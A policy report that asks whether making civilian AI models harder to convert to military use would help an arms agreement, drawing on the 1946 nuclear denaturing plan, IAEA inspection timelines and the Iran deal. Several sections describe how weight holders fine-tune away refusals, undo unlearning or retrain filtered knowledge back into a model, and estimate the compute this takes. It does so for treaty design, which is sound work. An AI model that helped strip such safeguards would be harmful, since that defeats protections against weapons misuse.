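# What higher conversion costs buy an AI agreement: delay, detectability or deterrence

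## Converting a civilian AI model, and what a treaty could want from making it harder

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on a broad body of data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Examples include the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and models that generate images or speech. Companies use them to write software, analyse contracts and answer customers. Armed forces can use them to read satellite images, plan operations and sort intelligence, and a single model can often do both civilian and military work. This overlap is a problem for any agreement to limit military AI, because a government could sign it, keep a civilian model, and later convert that model to forbidden uses with modest effort. Developers can build obstacles into a model that make conversion harder. How much this would help an agreement depends on whether the extra effort slows a violation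 down, exposes it, or makes it hard to pass off as an accident.

Training runs in two stages. In pretraining, the model works through a vast collection of material, much of it from the internet, and learns to predict patterns such as the next word of a sentence. What it learns is stored in its weights, the very large set of numbers that determine its response to any input. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, to make it more useful in general or to sharpen one particular ability. Pretraining a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of that year at roughly 10^25 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing, which causes most of the trouble for arms control.

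Who can fine-tune a model depends on who holds its weights. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests, so they can watch for misuse and close accounts. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model, outside the company's monitoring and terms of service. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper on foundation models and international security written at OpenAI, adds that weights fit into relatively small files, so a closed model can also be transferred without anyone easily noticing. A government that can give orders to its own country's developers needs neither open weights nor a covert transfer.

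### What conversion consists of

Conversion means adapting a civilian model to a military or weapons use that an agreement forbids. In one of Hickey's examples, an intelligence service has a pretrained model with a general ability to recognise objects and wants it to pick out the movements of an adversary's missiles. The service first needs data that the civilian developer never had, such as satellite images and sensor readings. Its engineers then fine-tune the model on that data. If the developer trained the model to decline military requests, the engineers also have to remove those refusals, which they can do with more fine-tuning.

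The model then needs more software work so that it can take in live data, present results to an operator, meet military security rules and exchange information with command systems that weren't designed to work with it. It also needs testing, because an error rate that is acceptable at a customer-service desk may be far too high for a unit that tracks missiles. The people who will rely on the system need training in new routines.

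Hickey calls the difficulty of converting a civilian AI model to military use the civilian-military convertibility cost. It has four components: research and development for the particular military application, pairing the model with military hardware, testing it in military settings, and making it compatible with existing defence systems. The definition covers deliberate conversion and unintentional conversion, as when a civilian project happens to produce something militarily useful. It also includes the speed of conversion. According to Hickey, the longer a conversion takes, the easier it is for other states to tell the civilian use from the military one. Arms-control scholars call this property distinguishability, a term Hickey takes from the theorists Vaynman and Volpe.

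Most of these expenses lie outside the model. A safeguard inside it can make new data and further training more expensive, but it doesn't change the price of a missile interceptor or a field trial. Its share of the total cost therefore depends heavily on the use. A drone has to navigate physical space on a small onboard computer, and Hickey notes that the models in military and commercial drones differ from those that the leading AI companies build. Putting a chatbot's underlying model into a drone would involve many engineering problems, and a safeguard in the weights would be a minor one. For military planning or weapons research, where size and response time matter less, there may be few other obstacles. A model that helps a retailer with logistics can help an army with supply, and one that answers customers' questions can, with some adaptation, sort intelligence reports.

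The expenses outside the model may also shrink. Hickey defines the spillover from civilian to military AI as the ratio y/x, where a civilian capability improvement of x per cent leads to a military improvement of y per cent. A ratio near 1 means that outsiders can hardly tell the two sectors apart. In mid-2024 Hickey judged the ratio to be low, because models were not reliable enough for many military settings and armed forces would have had to test them at length and retrain their staff. Hickey expected those hurdles to fall. If they do, the obstacles that developers deliberately build into models will make up a growing share of the remaining convertibility cost, which is a reason to take them seriously in a treaty even if they look small today.

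### Barriers built into a model

A conversion barrier is anything built into a model that makes conversion take more time, computing, data or skill. Developers have three main ways to build one. They can train the finished model to refuse certain requests, which blocks the ability without removing it. They can try to remove knowledge from the model after training, which researchers call unlearning. *DETER* (2026) describes one such method, which pushes the model's internal representations of a forbidden subject towards a random direction while preserving its representations of everything else. Developers can also filter the data, removing documents on the subject before pretraining so that the model never learns it, but they have to avoid removing too much of the related material that the model needs for ordinary work.

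All three are open to the same attack, in which someone who holds the weights fine-tunes the model on exactly the material the developer wanted to keep out of it. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much of this modification it survives, and its recovery cost is the computing or money needed to bring the lost ability back. Refusals have low tamper resistance, since fine-tuning can remove them. Unlearning has a poor record too; *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) refers to the "persistent struggles" of methods meant to withstand tampering. But *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found filtering more than ten times as resistant as the best safeguards added after training.

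That advantage is in dispute. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that leaving harmful documents out of training puts no limit on what the model can carry over from related subjects, or on how quickly further training will change it. A model that has read nothing about nerve agents may still know a great deal of chemistry. Because an ability the model never learned can still be easy to learn, the measured recovery costs matter more than how the method is classified. Some newer techniques also fall between the three types. *DETER* tests filtering combined with a procedure that actively suppresses the learning of a subject during pretraining, and other proposals would teach a model false information about a dangerous subject.

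Researchers developed these methods to prevent particular misuses, such as help with biological weapons, but military work is a broader category. Filtering suits fields that rest on specialised knowledge, because a developer can identify the documents that contain it. Warhead design is probably such a field, but strategy is not. Hickey points out that military strategy requires strategic awareness and long-term planning as well as domain knowledge, and businesses also want the first two. No developer could filter planning out of a model and still sell it. A treaty that relied on built-in barriers would therefore do better to forbid specific kinds of weapons work than all "military use".

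### What an agreement could gain

No agreement in force limits the conversion of civilian AI models. The closest thing to one between the two leading AI powers is an understanding that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described on 20 November 2026, after presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), both sides accept that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither government had explained how this would work. Even a fully worked-out version would not limit conversion, because a government could adapt any civilian model and still comply, as long as a person approved any major operation.

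Other talks have produced less that is relevant. The US and China agreed in September on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans to share testing methods. Neither step restricts what anyone may build. In Geneva, a UN-backed conference on autonomous weapons closed on 21 November with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The forum works by consensus, so any country can block a result. For now, what conversion barriers would do for a treaty is a question about treaty design.

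Suppose a group of states agrees not to adapt civilian AI models to design some class of weapon. Wasil and colleagues argue that states are much more likely to sign rules if they can detect violations. They want warning signs that are early, appearing before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, and reliable, making a violation very likely to be detected. Much of their paper concerns agreements with a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a training run needs permission or is forbidden. Fine-tuning an existing model could stay well below such a threshold. Making conversion harder might compensate by delaying violators, making them easier to detect, or deterring them.

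Making a civilian model harder to convert might delay a violation. If conversion takes two weeks, other governments will probably not learn of it until the weapon design is finished. If it takes ten months and they learn of it in the third, they have seven months to protest, impose sanctions or prepare a defence. The warning time is the period between the first sign of a violation and the point when its product is usable.

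A higher barrier to conversion might make the violation detectable. A dozen engineers with a rack of chips in an office building look like any other software team. If the barrier forced them to run a large data centre for weeks, the site would draw power and give off heat, which outside observers could look for. But Wasil and colleagues caution that rough measurements of energy use may pick up only large violations.

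Or it might help with deterrence, by showing that a violation was deliberate. If inspectors find a laboratory's model giving competent advice on the forbidden weapon, and ordinary civilian models can do the same, the laboratory's government can say that nobody intended it. That excuse will sometimes be true, since Hickey's definition allows for unintentional conversion. But if the developer had filtered the subject out, somebody must have collected the missing material and trained it back in, and the excuse becomes much harder to believe. Hickey notes that doubt over who was responsible for a cyberattack can undermine deterrence. Doubt over intent could have a similar effect on a treaty, because allies hesitate to punish what may have been a mistake.

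Delay and detectability don't always go together, although Hickey's definition of convertibility cost comes close to equating them when it ties slow conversion to easier recognition. Three people could spend a year assembling a dataset and leave almost no trace, while a government with a large cluster of chips might finish in days and be detected by every sensor pointed at the site.

A simple inequality, which is this report's own and not taken from the literature, shows where each effect enters a government's decision. Breaking the agreement pays when

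B > pC + K

where B is the gain from the violation, p the chance of being caught, C the penalty if caught, and K the cost of the conversion itself. Delay lowers B, because other states can respond before the product is of much use. Visibility raises p. Proof of intent raises C, since governments will punish a deliberate breach more severely than an apparent accident.

In an invented example, the gain from cheating (B) is 100, the chance of being caught (p) is one in five, the penalty (C) is 300 and the conversion cost (K) is 1. The right-hand side is then 61, so cheating is worthwhile. It is still worthwhile if conversion becomes ten times as expensive, which raises the right-hand side only to 70. But if delay halves the gain to 50, cheating is no longer worthwhile. With the gain back at 100, doubling either the chance of being caught or the penalty also removes the incentive, because the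 right-hand side rises to 121. If only K changed, it would have to reach 40 to stop the violation. A higher conversion cost therefore matters by itself only if it is comparable to the gain, or if the expected penalty has already brought the government close to giving up the idea.

The inequality treats a state as a single calculating actor with no doubts about its own numbers, and nobody can put real figures on B or C, which stand for things like military advantage and the loss of allies. It also makes the terms look more independent than they are. A penalty has no effect unless somebody discovers the breach, so with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being caught, even a C of 600 adds only 6 to the right-hand side. Delay also depends on discovery, because a rival that hears nothing during a ten-month conversion has no more time to respond than if the conversion had taken a fortnight. Getting the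 weapon later is still worth something to other states, but most of the fall in B comes from what their governments do in the meantime.

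## The 1946 plan to denature nuclear fuel

Governments first met the conversion problem in nuclear energy. The uranium-235 and plutonium that fuel reactors are also the explosives in atomic bombs, so a country with a nuclear power industry has much of what it needs for weapons. In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, looked for a way to spread nuclear power without spreading nuclear weapons. David Lilienthal chaired the board of consultants that wrote the committee's proposal, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, was a member. The government published *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* on 28 March. It contains the earliest clear proposal to support an arms agreement with a conversion barrier.

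The consultants wanted an international agency to own and run everything they classed as dangerous: uranium mining, enrichment (raising the share of uranium-235), plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest. The consultants did not trust a treaty that let each country run its own nuclear industry under foreign inspection. They considered giving the agency the whole field, but they expected such a monopoly to cause resentment and lose support, so they needed a test for what could stay in national hands. An activity passed if it could not physically contribute to a weapon, even under little supervision and whatever its operators intended. Small research reactors passed easily because they held too little material to matter. Large power reactors held more, but denaturing let the consultants class some of them as safe.

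### How denaturing works

The word "denature" comes from the alcohol trade. Manufacturers add a poison to industrial alcohol so that people won't drink it, though it still burns and dissolves paint. Denaturing nuclear fuel means adding an isotope. Isotopes are forms of one element whose atoms differ slightly in mass. They behave alike in chemical reactions but can behave very differently when a neutron hits them.

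The additive for uranium is uranium-238, which makes up more than 99 per cent of the natural metal. Most commercial reactors run on uranium that contains only 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) note in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* that fuel this dilute cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. A chemist can purify denatured alcohol, but no ordinary chemical process can separate the two uranium isotopes. Recovering the uranium-235 requires sorting atoms by mass, in the kind of plant that the Manhattan Project built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War.

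The consultants believed that plutonium could be denatured in the same way. They didn't name the isotopes they had in mind because the technical details were secret. They claimed that no known method would turn denatured material into an effective explosive until somebody removed the additive. They also doubted that a more advanced bomb could work with the additive still in place, and said that developing one would take a very large scientific effort. For plutonium, this second claim turned out to be wrong.

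### Three gains from one barrier

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* considers a government that seizes the fuel of a large power reactor running on denatured material. The government would have to shut down the reactor, clean the fuel of radioactive waste products, separate the explosive isotope from the denaturant and set up plants to make weapons. The consultants thought it might take two or three years to make a small number of bombs this way.

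The case for detectability rested on the separation step, which required complex installations. These would be smaller than Oak Ridge or Hanford, the wartime plutonium works, but would still take a large effort and scarce engineering skill. The consultants gave the "spectacular character" of the whole sequence as one reason for calling such reactors safe. They addressed proof of intent less directly. They did not discuss what a government might say in its defence, but they wanted safety that didn't depend on the motives of whoever ran the plant. A government would not close a power station and build an isotope-separation works by mistake, so doing both would be evidence of intent.

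The plan required at least light supervision of the design and operation of the reactors, to make sure that no one slipped in ordinary uranium or thorium, from which a reactor breeds new bomb material. The agency would also have to make the denatured fuel in dangerous reactors, generating about one kilowatt in them for every kilowatt from a safe reactor, so roughly half of any large nuclear industry would stay under its monopoly. The estimate of two or three years is hard to attribute to denaturing alone, because it covers the entire route to a bomb. Hickey's convertibility cost is similar, since much of it lies outside the model.

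### The scientists' statement of 9 April

Twelve days after the plan's publication, the State Department (1946) released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, to correct many readers' impression that denaturing was a complete solution. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, had convened the group. The scientists estimated that building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, or some months if the plants already existed. Without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed, they thought it unwise to count on denaturing for even a year's delay.

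The scientists also said that, with some explosives, denaturing would make a weapon much weaker but would not prevent one from being made. A control system based on denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety, though they thought denaturing would probably help within the larger plan.

Their estimate is the time to build a plant plus the time to run it, and most of the total is construction. Oppenheimer and his colleagues could count on the construction time only because their plan classed enrichment as a dangerous activity, so no country would own a separation plant. Most of the delay from denaturing therefore depended on the ban on plants. The other two gains also depended on the ban, because a country that already enriched uranium for its power stations would have nothing conspicuous to build and an innocent explanation for its plant.

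### What became of the idea

The agency was never created. The US put a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union opposed it, and countries went on to build their own reactors and enrichment plants. Denaturing had depended on the agency, and without it the outcome differed for the two materials.

Plutonium that stays in a working reactor for a long time gathers heavier isotopes, so ordinary power stations produce a mixture called reactor-grade plutonium, which is probably close to what the consultants had in mind. The US successfully tested a device containing this material in Nevada in 1962, according to the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*. The department's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) concluded that both unsophisticated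 and advanced weapon-makers could use it. A panel of the US National Academies had reached the same position in 1995, writing that plutonium "cannot be isotopically diluted" to keep it out of weapons. International inspectors work on that assumption. The 2022 safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts all plutonium in the same class as highly enriched uranium, except plutonium that is at least 80 per cent plutonium-238, a rare isotope.

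The consultants warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", and that an agency unable to keep re-examining it would deserve no confidence. They did not foresee how unevenly governments would learn of changes. The US government declassified the 1962 result only in July 1977, so for fifteen years any other government that trusted the published science could have overrated the barrier. An AI agreement would run the same risk. A state that finds a cheap way to undo a safeguard has a strong reason to keep it secret, and its partners would go on relying on an outdated estimate of the recovery cost.

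Diluting uranium did work. The IAEA glossary classes low-enriched uranium as "indirect use" material because it needs further processing before it can be used in a weapon. After the Cold War the US agreed to buy 500 tons of highly enriched Russian uranium, and the National Academies panel describes the plan to blend it down into reactor fuel, which was denaturing on an industrial scale.

The official boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium is 20 per cent uranium-235. In 1954 the general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear programme, recommended treating uranium of up to 10 per cent as useless for weapons in any amount, and uranium of between 10 and 20 per cent as useless only in limited quantities. According to Kemp and colleagues, the commission then allowed exports of up to 20 per cent within those limits, but its later domestic security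 rules exempted uranium below 20 per cent in any quantity. This mattered little while only small research reactors used such fuel.

Several new reactor designs would use this fuel in far larger amounts, and Kemp and colleagues want the limit for power reactors lowered to between 10 and 12 per cent. The American Nuclear Society replied that making a weapon from the fuel would be extremely complex, and impossible with some types of it. Jill Hruby, head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, took no side on the number in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (2025), but wrote that the agency was finalising plans to commission a National Academies report. After seventy years, specialists still disagree about the enrichment level at which this conversion barrier, the best studied of any, stops working.

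The uranium limit also depends on the scientists' condition of April 1946. Kemp and colleagues attribute its success to the small number of countries that can enrich, since most governments cannot upgrade the fuel they buy. Keeping that number small has been difficult. In *Proliferation Resistance* (2009), Pilat, an analyst at Los Alamos, points to the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network, which spread enrichment technology, and to the difficulty of detecting hidden centrifuge plants. The consultants had pictured plants like those at Oak Ridge instead. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited centrifuges as well as uranium, for much the same reason that the consultants wanted enrichment under the agency.

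### Six measures in place of one

Interest in technical barriers revived in the 1970s under the name proliferation resistance, meaning the features of a nuclear energy system that impede its host state from using it to get weapons. Two large studies that reported in 1980, one American and one international, concluded that no technical arrangement would be immune to a state determined to have the bomb, according to the Generation IV International Forum's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011). In the method used by the forum, a group of governments that develops new reactor types together, analysts list the routes a state could take to a weapon, including secret plants outside the civilian system, and rate each route on six measures. The table lists these measures, with the nearest equivalent for an AI model added as an analogy.

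| Measure | What analysts estimate | Nearest equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | The skill and handling capacity needed to overcome the barriers | The expertise needed to restore a missing ability |
| Cost | Money and staff, including any new facilities | Computing, data and salaries |
| Time | The minimum time to overcome the barriers | Weeks or months from the first step to a usable model |
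| Material type | How well the material suits an explosive | How well the converted model performs against one built for the purpose |
| Detection probability | The chance that inspectors notice at some point along the route | The chance that monitors notice the data collection, the training or the use |
| Detection resource efficiency | How far inspectors' staff, equipment and money go | The effort needed to watch each laboratory or data centre |

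Denaturing was supposed to achieve most of these with a single additive, which would make conversion difficult, expensive, slow and conspicuous, and would also spoil the material. Rating them separately shows that a barrier can score well on one and badly on another. For example, a small centrifuge plant can be hard to master but easy to hide.

In the inequality B > pC + K, the cost measure corresponds to K, the time measure affects the gain B, and the two detection measures affect p, the chance of being caught. No measure on the list corresponds to C, the penalty, which proof of intent would affect. The forum's analysts assume a state has already decided to seek weapons and ask how the system would respond, so they don't need to measure how guilty the state would look. An AI agreement can't assume intent, since conversion can be unintentional.

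Specialists make modest claims for technical barriers. Pilat writes that no such measure can physically prevent a state from acquiring nuclear weapons once it has decided to; a barrier can only add difficulty, cost and time. Barriers do least against technologically advanced states, which can usually remove them by processing the material, and more against terrorists and other non-state groups. In the National Research Council's workshop summary, *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2011), the nuclear engineer William Charlton says that a state can eventually succeed and that the question is how long it needs. At the same workshop, Robert Bari, a physicist who co-chaired the forum's working group, reported one firm lesson from its studies, that how easily inspectors can do their job in a facility matters a great deal.

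Barriers that make misuse harder can also make it harder to detect. Pilat gives the example of leaving highly radioactive material mixed in with plutonium. The radiation deters thieves, but it also interferes with the measurements that inspectors use to account for the plutonium. Barriers can cause political disputes too. Advanced states may call them pointless for themselves but press other states to adopt them, which those states will see as discrimination. The governments best placed to convert an AI model would be those with the most chips and the best engineers, and a treaty that mainly hampered the others would draw the same complaint.

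### The separation plant in AI

The scientists' condition has a counterpart in AI, though the chemistry of denaturing does not. To convert a model with a subject filtered out of its training data, a government needs chips and a dataset on that subject. Data centres that serve civilian customers already have the chips and can run the fine-tuning, so the government needs no new building that would delay the conversion or that outsiders could notice.

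The dataset may not exist yet, and collecting it could be the slowest part. If collection takes eight months and training takes two weeks, a government that starts from nothing needs eight and a half months, while one that gathered the documents before signing needs only two weeks. The second government could have done so without breaking any rule, because an institute that studies defences against chemical weapons has good reasons to hold much of the same material.

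Copying makes the condition even harder to satisfy. Each additional bomb requires putting more denatured uranium through a separation plant, but a model needs to be converted only once. Anyone who gets the converted weights can use them, so one conversion by an ally, or by a stranger who posts the file online, ends the delay for everyone. The 1946 plan dealt with its version of the problem by putting every separation plant under one agency. An AI agreement that relied on delay would need comparable assurance about datasets and already converted models, which are far easier to hide than the separation plants at Oak Ridge.

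## The case that higher costs buy warning time

The 1946 plan failed, but the nuclear inspection system that grew up afterwards still relies on delay. Governments accept that a country with reactors could turn some of its material into a bomb, and they try to make sure that somebody would notice before it finished. The best argument for conversion barriers in AI follows the same reasoning. An agreement gives its members enough warning if

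conversion time > detection time + decision time + response time

where the three terms on the right are how long other governments need to learn of a violation, agree on what to do and do it. Suppose they need three months to notice, one to decide and four to respond. A violator who can convert a model in seven months will finish first, and one who needs nine months will not. Nobody knows the real figures in advance, so every week that a barrier adds improves the odds that the other governments act in time.

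Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts a price on that time. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development while either may secretly carry on. Monitors uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings per month, and the programme needs w months to succeed. The chance of catching it in time is then 1 − e^(−mw), and cheating doesn't pay if

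m ≥ ξ/w, with ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

Here T is a country's payoff if it cheats and no one responds, C is its payoff from cooperating, and R is its payoff from an open race. The monitoring needed is inversely proportional to the time a violation takes, so doubling that time halves the monitoring needed.

Gan's illustrative payoffs of 3.2, 2.5 and 1.0 make ξ about 0.38. If a violation takes twelve months, 0.032 findings per month are enough to sustain an agreement, even though they give only a 32 per cent chance of exposure in time. A two-week violation would require about 0.83 findings per month, 26 times as many. The governments in the example won't pay for more than 0.056 findings per month, because above that rate monitoring costs them more than they gain from cooperating. They can therefore sustain an agreement only against violations that take about seven months or longer.

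Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and w in the model is the time a country needs to overtake a paused rival, so the seven months are not a target for conversion barriers. The inverse relationship should still carry over. In the inequality B > pC + K, a longer conversion therefore lowers the gain B and also raises p, the chance that monitors catch the violator before the work is done.

### The timetable of nuclear inspectors

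The IAEA has long used estimates of conversion time, the time a country would need to turn nuclear material into the finished metal components of a bomb. These estimates vary with the starting material, and the agency's detection goals, listed in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2001), vary with the estimates.

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
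| The same materials as oxides, other compounds or unused mixed fuel | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

A detection goal is the longest time that should pass between a diversion of material and its discovery, and inspectors use it to plan how often to visit a site. Under the 2001 glossary, detection time should roughly match conversion time. A barrier that slows conversion therefore lets inspectors check less often. They can check low-enriched uranium about once a year, but they have to check separated plutonium about once a month.

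The agency's estimates pessimistically assume that the country already has every workshop it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute metals, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. An equally cautious estimate for an AI agreement would assume that the violator had already collected its dataset and installed its chips. It would count only the training time as delay, leaving out the slow work of gathering documents on a filtered subject.

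Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, found the shortest estimate, seven to ten days, reasonable because Los Alamos probably made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. The one-month detection goal made less sense to Cochran because it is longer than the conversion it is supposed to catch. A month is also far too short for diplomacy, since the agency's staff could hardly finish a report to its governing board in that time, and the board would still have to go to the UN Security Council. Cochran adds that tight budgets and reluctant member countries kept actual inspections less frequent than the goals required.

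So the nuclear system does not satisfy the inequality at the head of this section for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Only deterrence remains, the hope that a government will not start something it expects inspectors to discover. The argument from delay is much stronger for low-enriched uranium, where the barrier gives other governments months.

### The one-year clock in the Iran deal

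In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, governments negotiated over a specific amount of delay, measured by breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. ECFR's *The Iran nuclear deal* gives estimates of two to three months before the deal and at least twelve months under it. US negotiators had instructions to obtain a breakout time of one year and keep it for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020).

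Breakout time depends on how much uranium a country has, how enriched it already is and how many centrifuges are available to enrich it further. In July 2015 Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges installed, about 10,200 of them enriching, according to *Section 3* of the Arms Control Association's guide to the deal. The deal limited Iran to 5,060 enriching centrifuges for ten years and a stockpile of at most 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas, according to the guide's *Appendix D*. Analysts' breakout estimates left out the further time Iran would need to turn the uranium into a weapon, so the real warning would have been longer than they estimated.

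For a while Iran kept to these limits, and in January 2019 the US intelligence agencies reported that the deal had lengthened Iran's breakout time from a few months to about a year, as the Arms Control Association (2021) notes. But the limits were due to expire. Even if Iran had complied in full, its breakout time would have fallen to about ten weeks in year 13 and under three weeks by year 16, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*.

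The deal broke down long before that. The US withdrew in 2018, although the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation judges that the deal's verification had been effective. 6abc's *What was in the Iran nuclear deal* recounts that Iran announced in January 2020 that it would no longer observe the operational limits. By that December, the estimated breakout time had fallen to three or four months. In June 2025 the US and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let the IAEA into those sites since.

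A wider war began with US and Israeli strikes in late February 2026. Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reported that by June the US and Iran had signed a preliminary deal and opened talks that were expected to cover the nuclear programme. In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). On 19 November the US, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran to let inspectors back in. If inspectors can't count a country's nuclear material and machines, nobody can reliably calculate its breakout time.

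Supporters of delay can fairly point to the years when the limits held and the estimate stayed near twelve months. The agreement's collapse had little to do with the calculation behind that estimate. But it shows how quickly the added warning time can disappear when the limits are reversible, because a government can reinstall centrifuges much faster than diplomats can negotiate their removal.

### How much notice an AI agreement would need

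Few authors have estimated how long governments would need to respond to a violation of an AI agreement. The nearest figures come from proposals about withdrawal, where a country leaves openly and the others want time to adjust. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and is starting to build the data centre. The members need enough notice to stay ahead of that country. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale would take twelve. Finke recommends four months' notice. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets a twelve-month period in which the departing country has to remove its large chip clusters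 under supervision.

A secret violator gives no notice, so a conversion barrier would have to provide the months of warning that a withdrawal clause provides when a party leaves openly. Four months is a reasonable minimum if the response involves building anything large. Governments could impose sanctions or suspend trade more quickly.

Another proposal, from Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is to divide the chips in a data centre into pods of about 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. A pod that answers users' questions mostly sends and receives text, about 85 kilobytes per second in their example. Pods that train a large model together have to exchange corrections to all of its weights, about 131 gigabytes per second. Developers could greatly reduce that traffic, so Scher and Thiergart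 allow for a ten-thousandfold reduction and then set a limit of 125 kilobytes per second. Text would still get through, but a large training run would take about a hundred times as long, so a one-month run would last more than eight years.

The hundredfold slowdown is a goal for the links between chips, and no one has achieved anything like it with safeguards inside a model. It would not affect a fine-tuning job small enough to run on a single pod. Scher and Thiergart also acknowledge that a government could easily restore the fast connections if it changed its mind, as the US did when it left the Iran deal.

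In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, makes a political case for warning. Daley considers an agreement under which the US and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. Each would get what Daley calls reciprocal warning, a lower risk that the other surprises it. This is a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, but probably easier to reach, because neither government would have to give up anything it wants to build.

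According to Daley, the bargain works only if both sides expect development to continue, neither believes that a small temporary lead would become a lasting monopoly, and an emergency effort to catch up would cost more than secrecy is worth. If a short lead could be decisive, the country in front would have no reason to give warning. Daley also worries about monitoring. Better monitoring reveals more about a country's laboratories and chips, so the country restricts access. This increases its rival's doubts, and the rival demands still more access.

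Conversion barriers fit this kind of agreement well because they would only have to delay military use long enough for a rival to prepare. But fine-tuning could stay far below a threshold that Daley and others designed for training runs, and whether a barrier causes enough delay has to be calculated.

### How long a conversion would take

The time that a training job takes is roughly

time in seconds = FLOP / (number of chips × 3.3 × 10^14)

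where 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second is a realistic working rate for one H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The smallest job in the table is about what it takes to undo one of today's built-in safeguards. The largest is ten times the computing that Wasil and colleagues attributed to the most powerful models of 2024.

| Size of the job | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP | 8 | About 2.5 hours |
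| 10^23 FLOP | 1,000 | About 3.5 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 | About 350 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | About 35 days |

The smallest barrier gives no useful warning, because the conversion would be finished before anyone could respond. At 10^23 FLOP, the warning time depends on how many chips the converter has. A group with eight chips would need more than fourteen months, while a government with 1,000 chips would need half a week. If the government were limited to one of Scher and Thiergart's 128-chip pods, it would need about 27 days. Limits on hardware and barriers in models therefore reinforce each other, just as the Iran deal restricted both centrifuges and uranium.

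To delay a government with 10,000 chips for Finke's four months, a barrier would have to take about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to remove, more than three times the 2024 figure for an entire leading model. A violator would not use more compute to remove a barrier inside a model than it would need to train a new one from scratch. The delays in the bottom two rows are therefore close to the longest any developer could build in, and even they would give ample warning only against a government with a limited number of chips.

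These figures cover only the computing. A real conversion also takes failed attempts, testing and engineering work, which could easily take longer than the training. Cautious treaty drafters couldn't count on much of that extra time, because the work could be done beforehand, just as the IAEA assumes rehearsed processes and ready workshops.

The delay also shrinks over time. If a government's computing doubles every six months, the rate that Gan assumes, the 350-day job takes about 22 days two years later. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, warn that the computing needed for dangerous abilities may fall as well, which would shorten the job further. In Gan's model, a rival needs twelve months to catch up at the start of a pause, but only 8.6 months a year later. Monitors who took ten months to find a violation at that point would still meet a fixed one-year standard,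 but they would find it too late. Any promise of warning time in an AI agreement would therefore need regular revision, nearly always downward.

### Whether anyone sees the clock start

A long conversion gives no warning if it remains secret until the end. Daley writes that a regime that detects a prohibited run only after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) made a similar criticism of the Iran deal, arguing that the Obama administration was not demanding inspections thorough enough to rule out a significant stock of undeclared centrifuges. A one-year breakout estimate based on declared centrifuges would mean little if Iran were also running undeclared ones.

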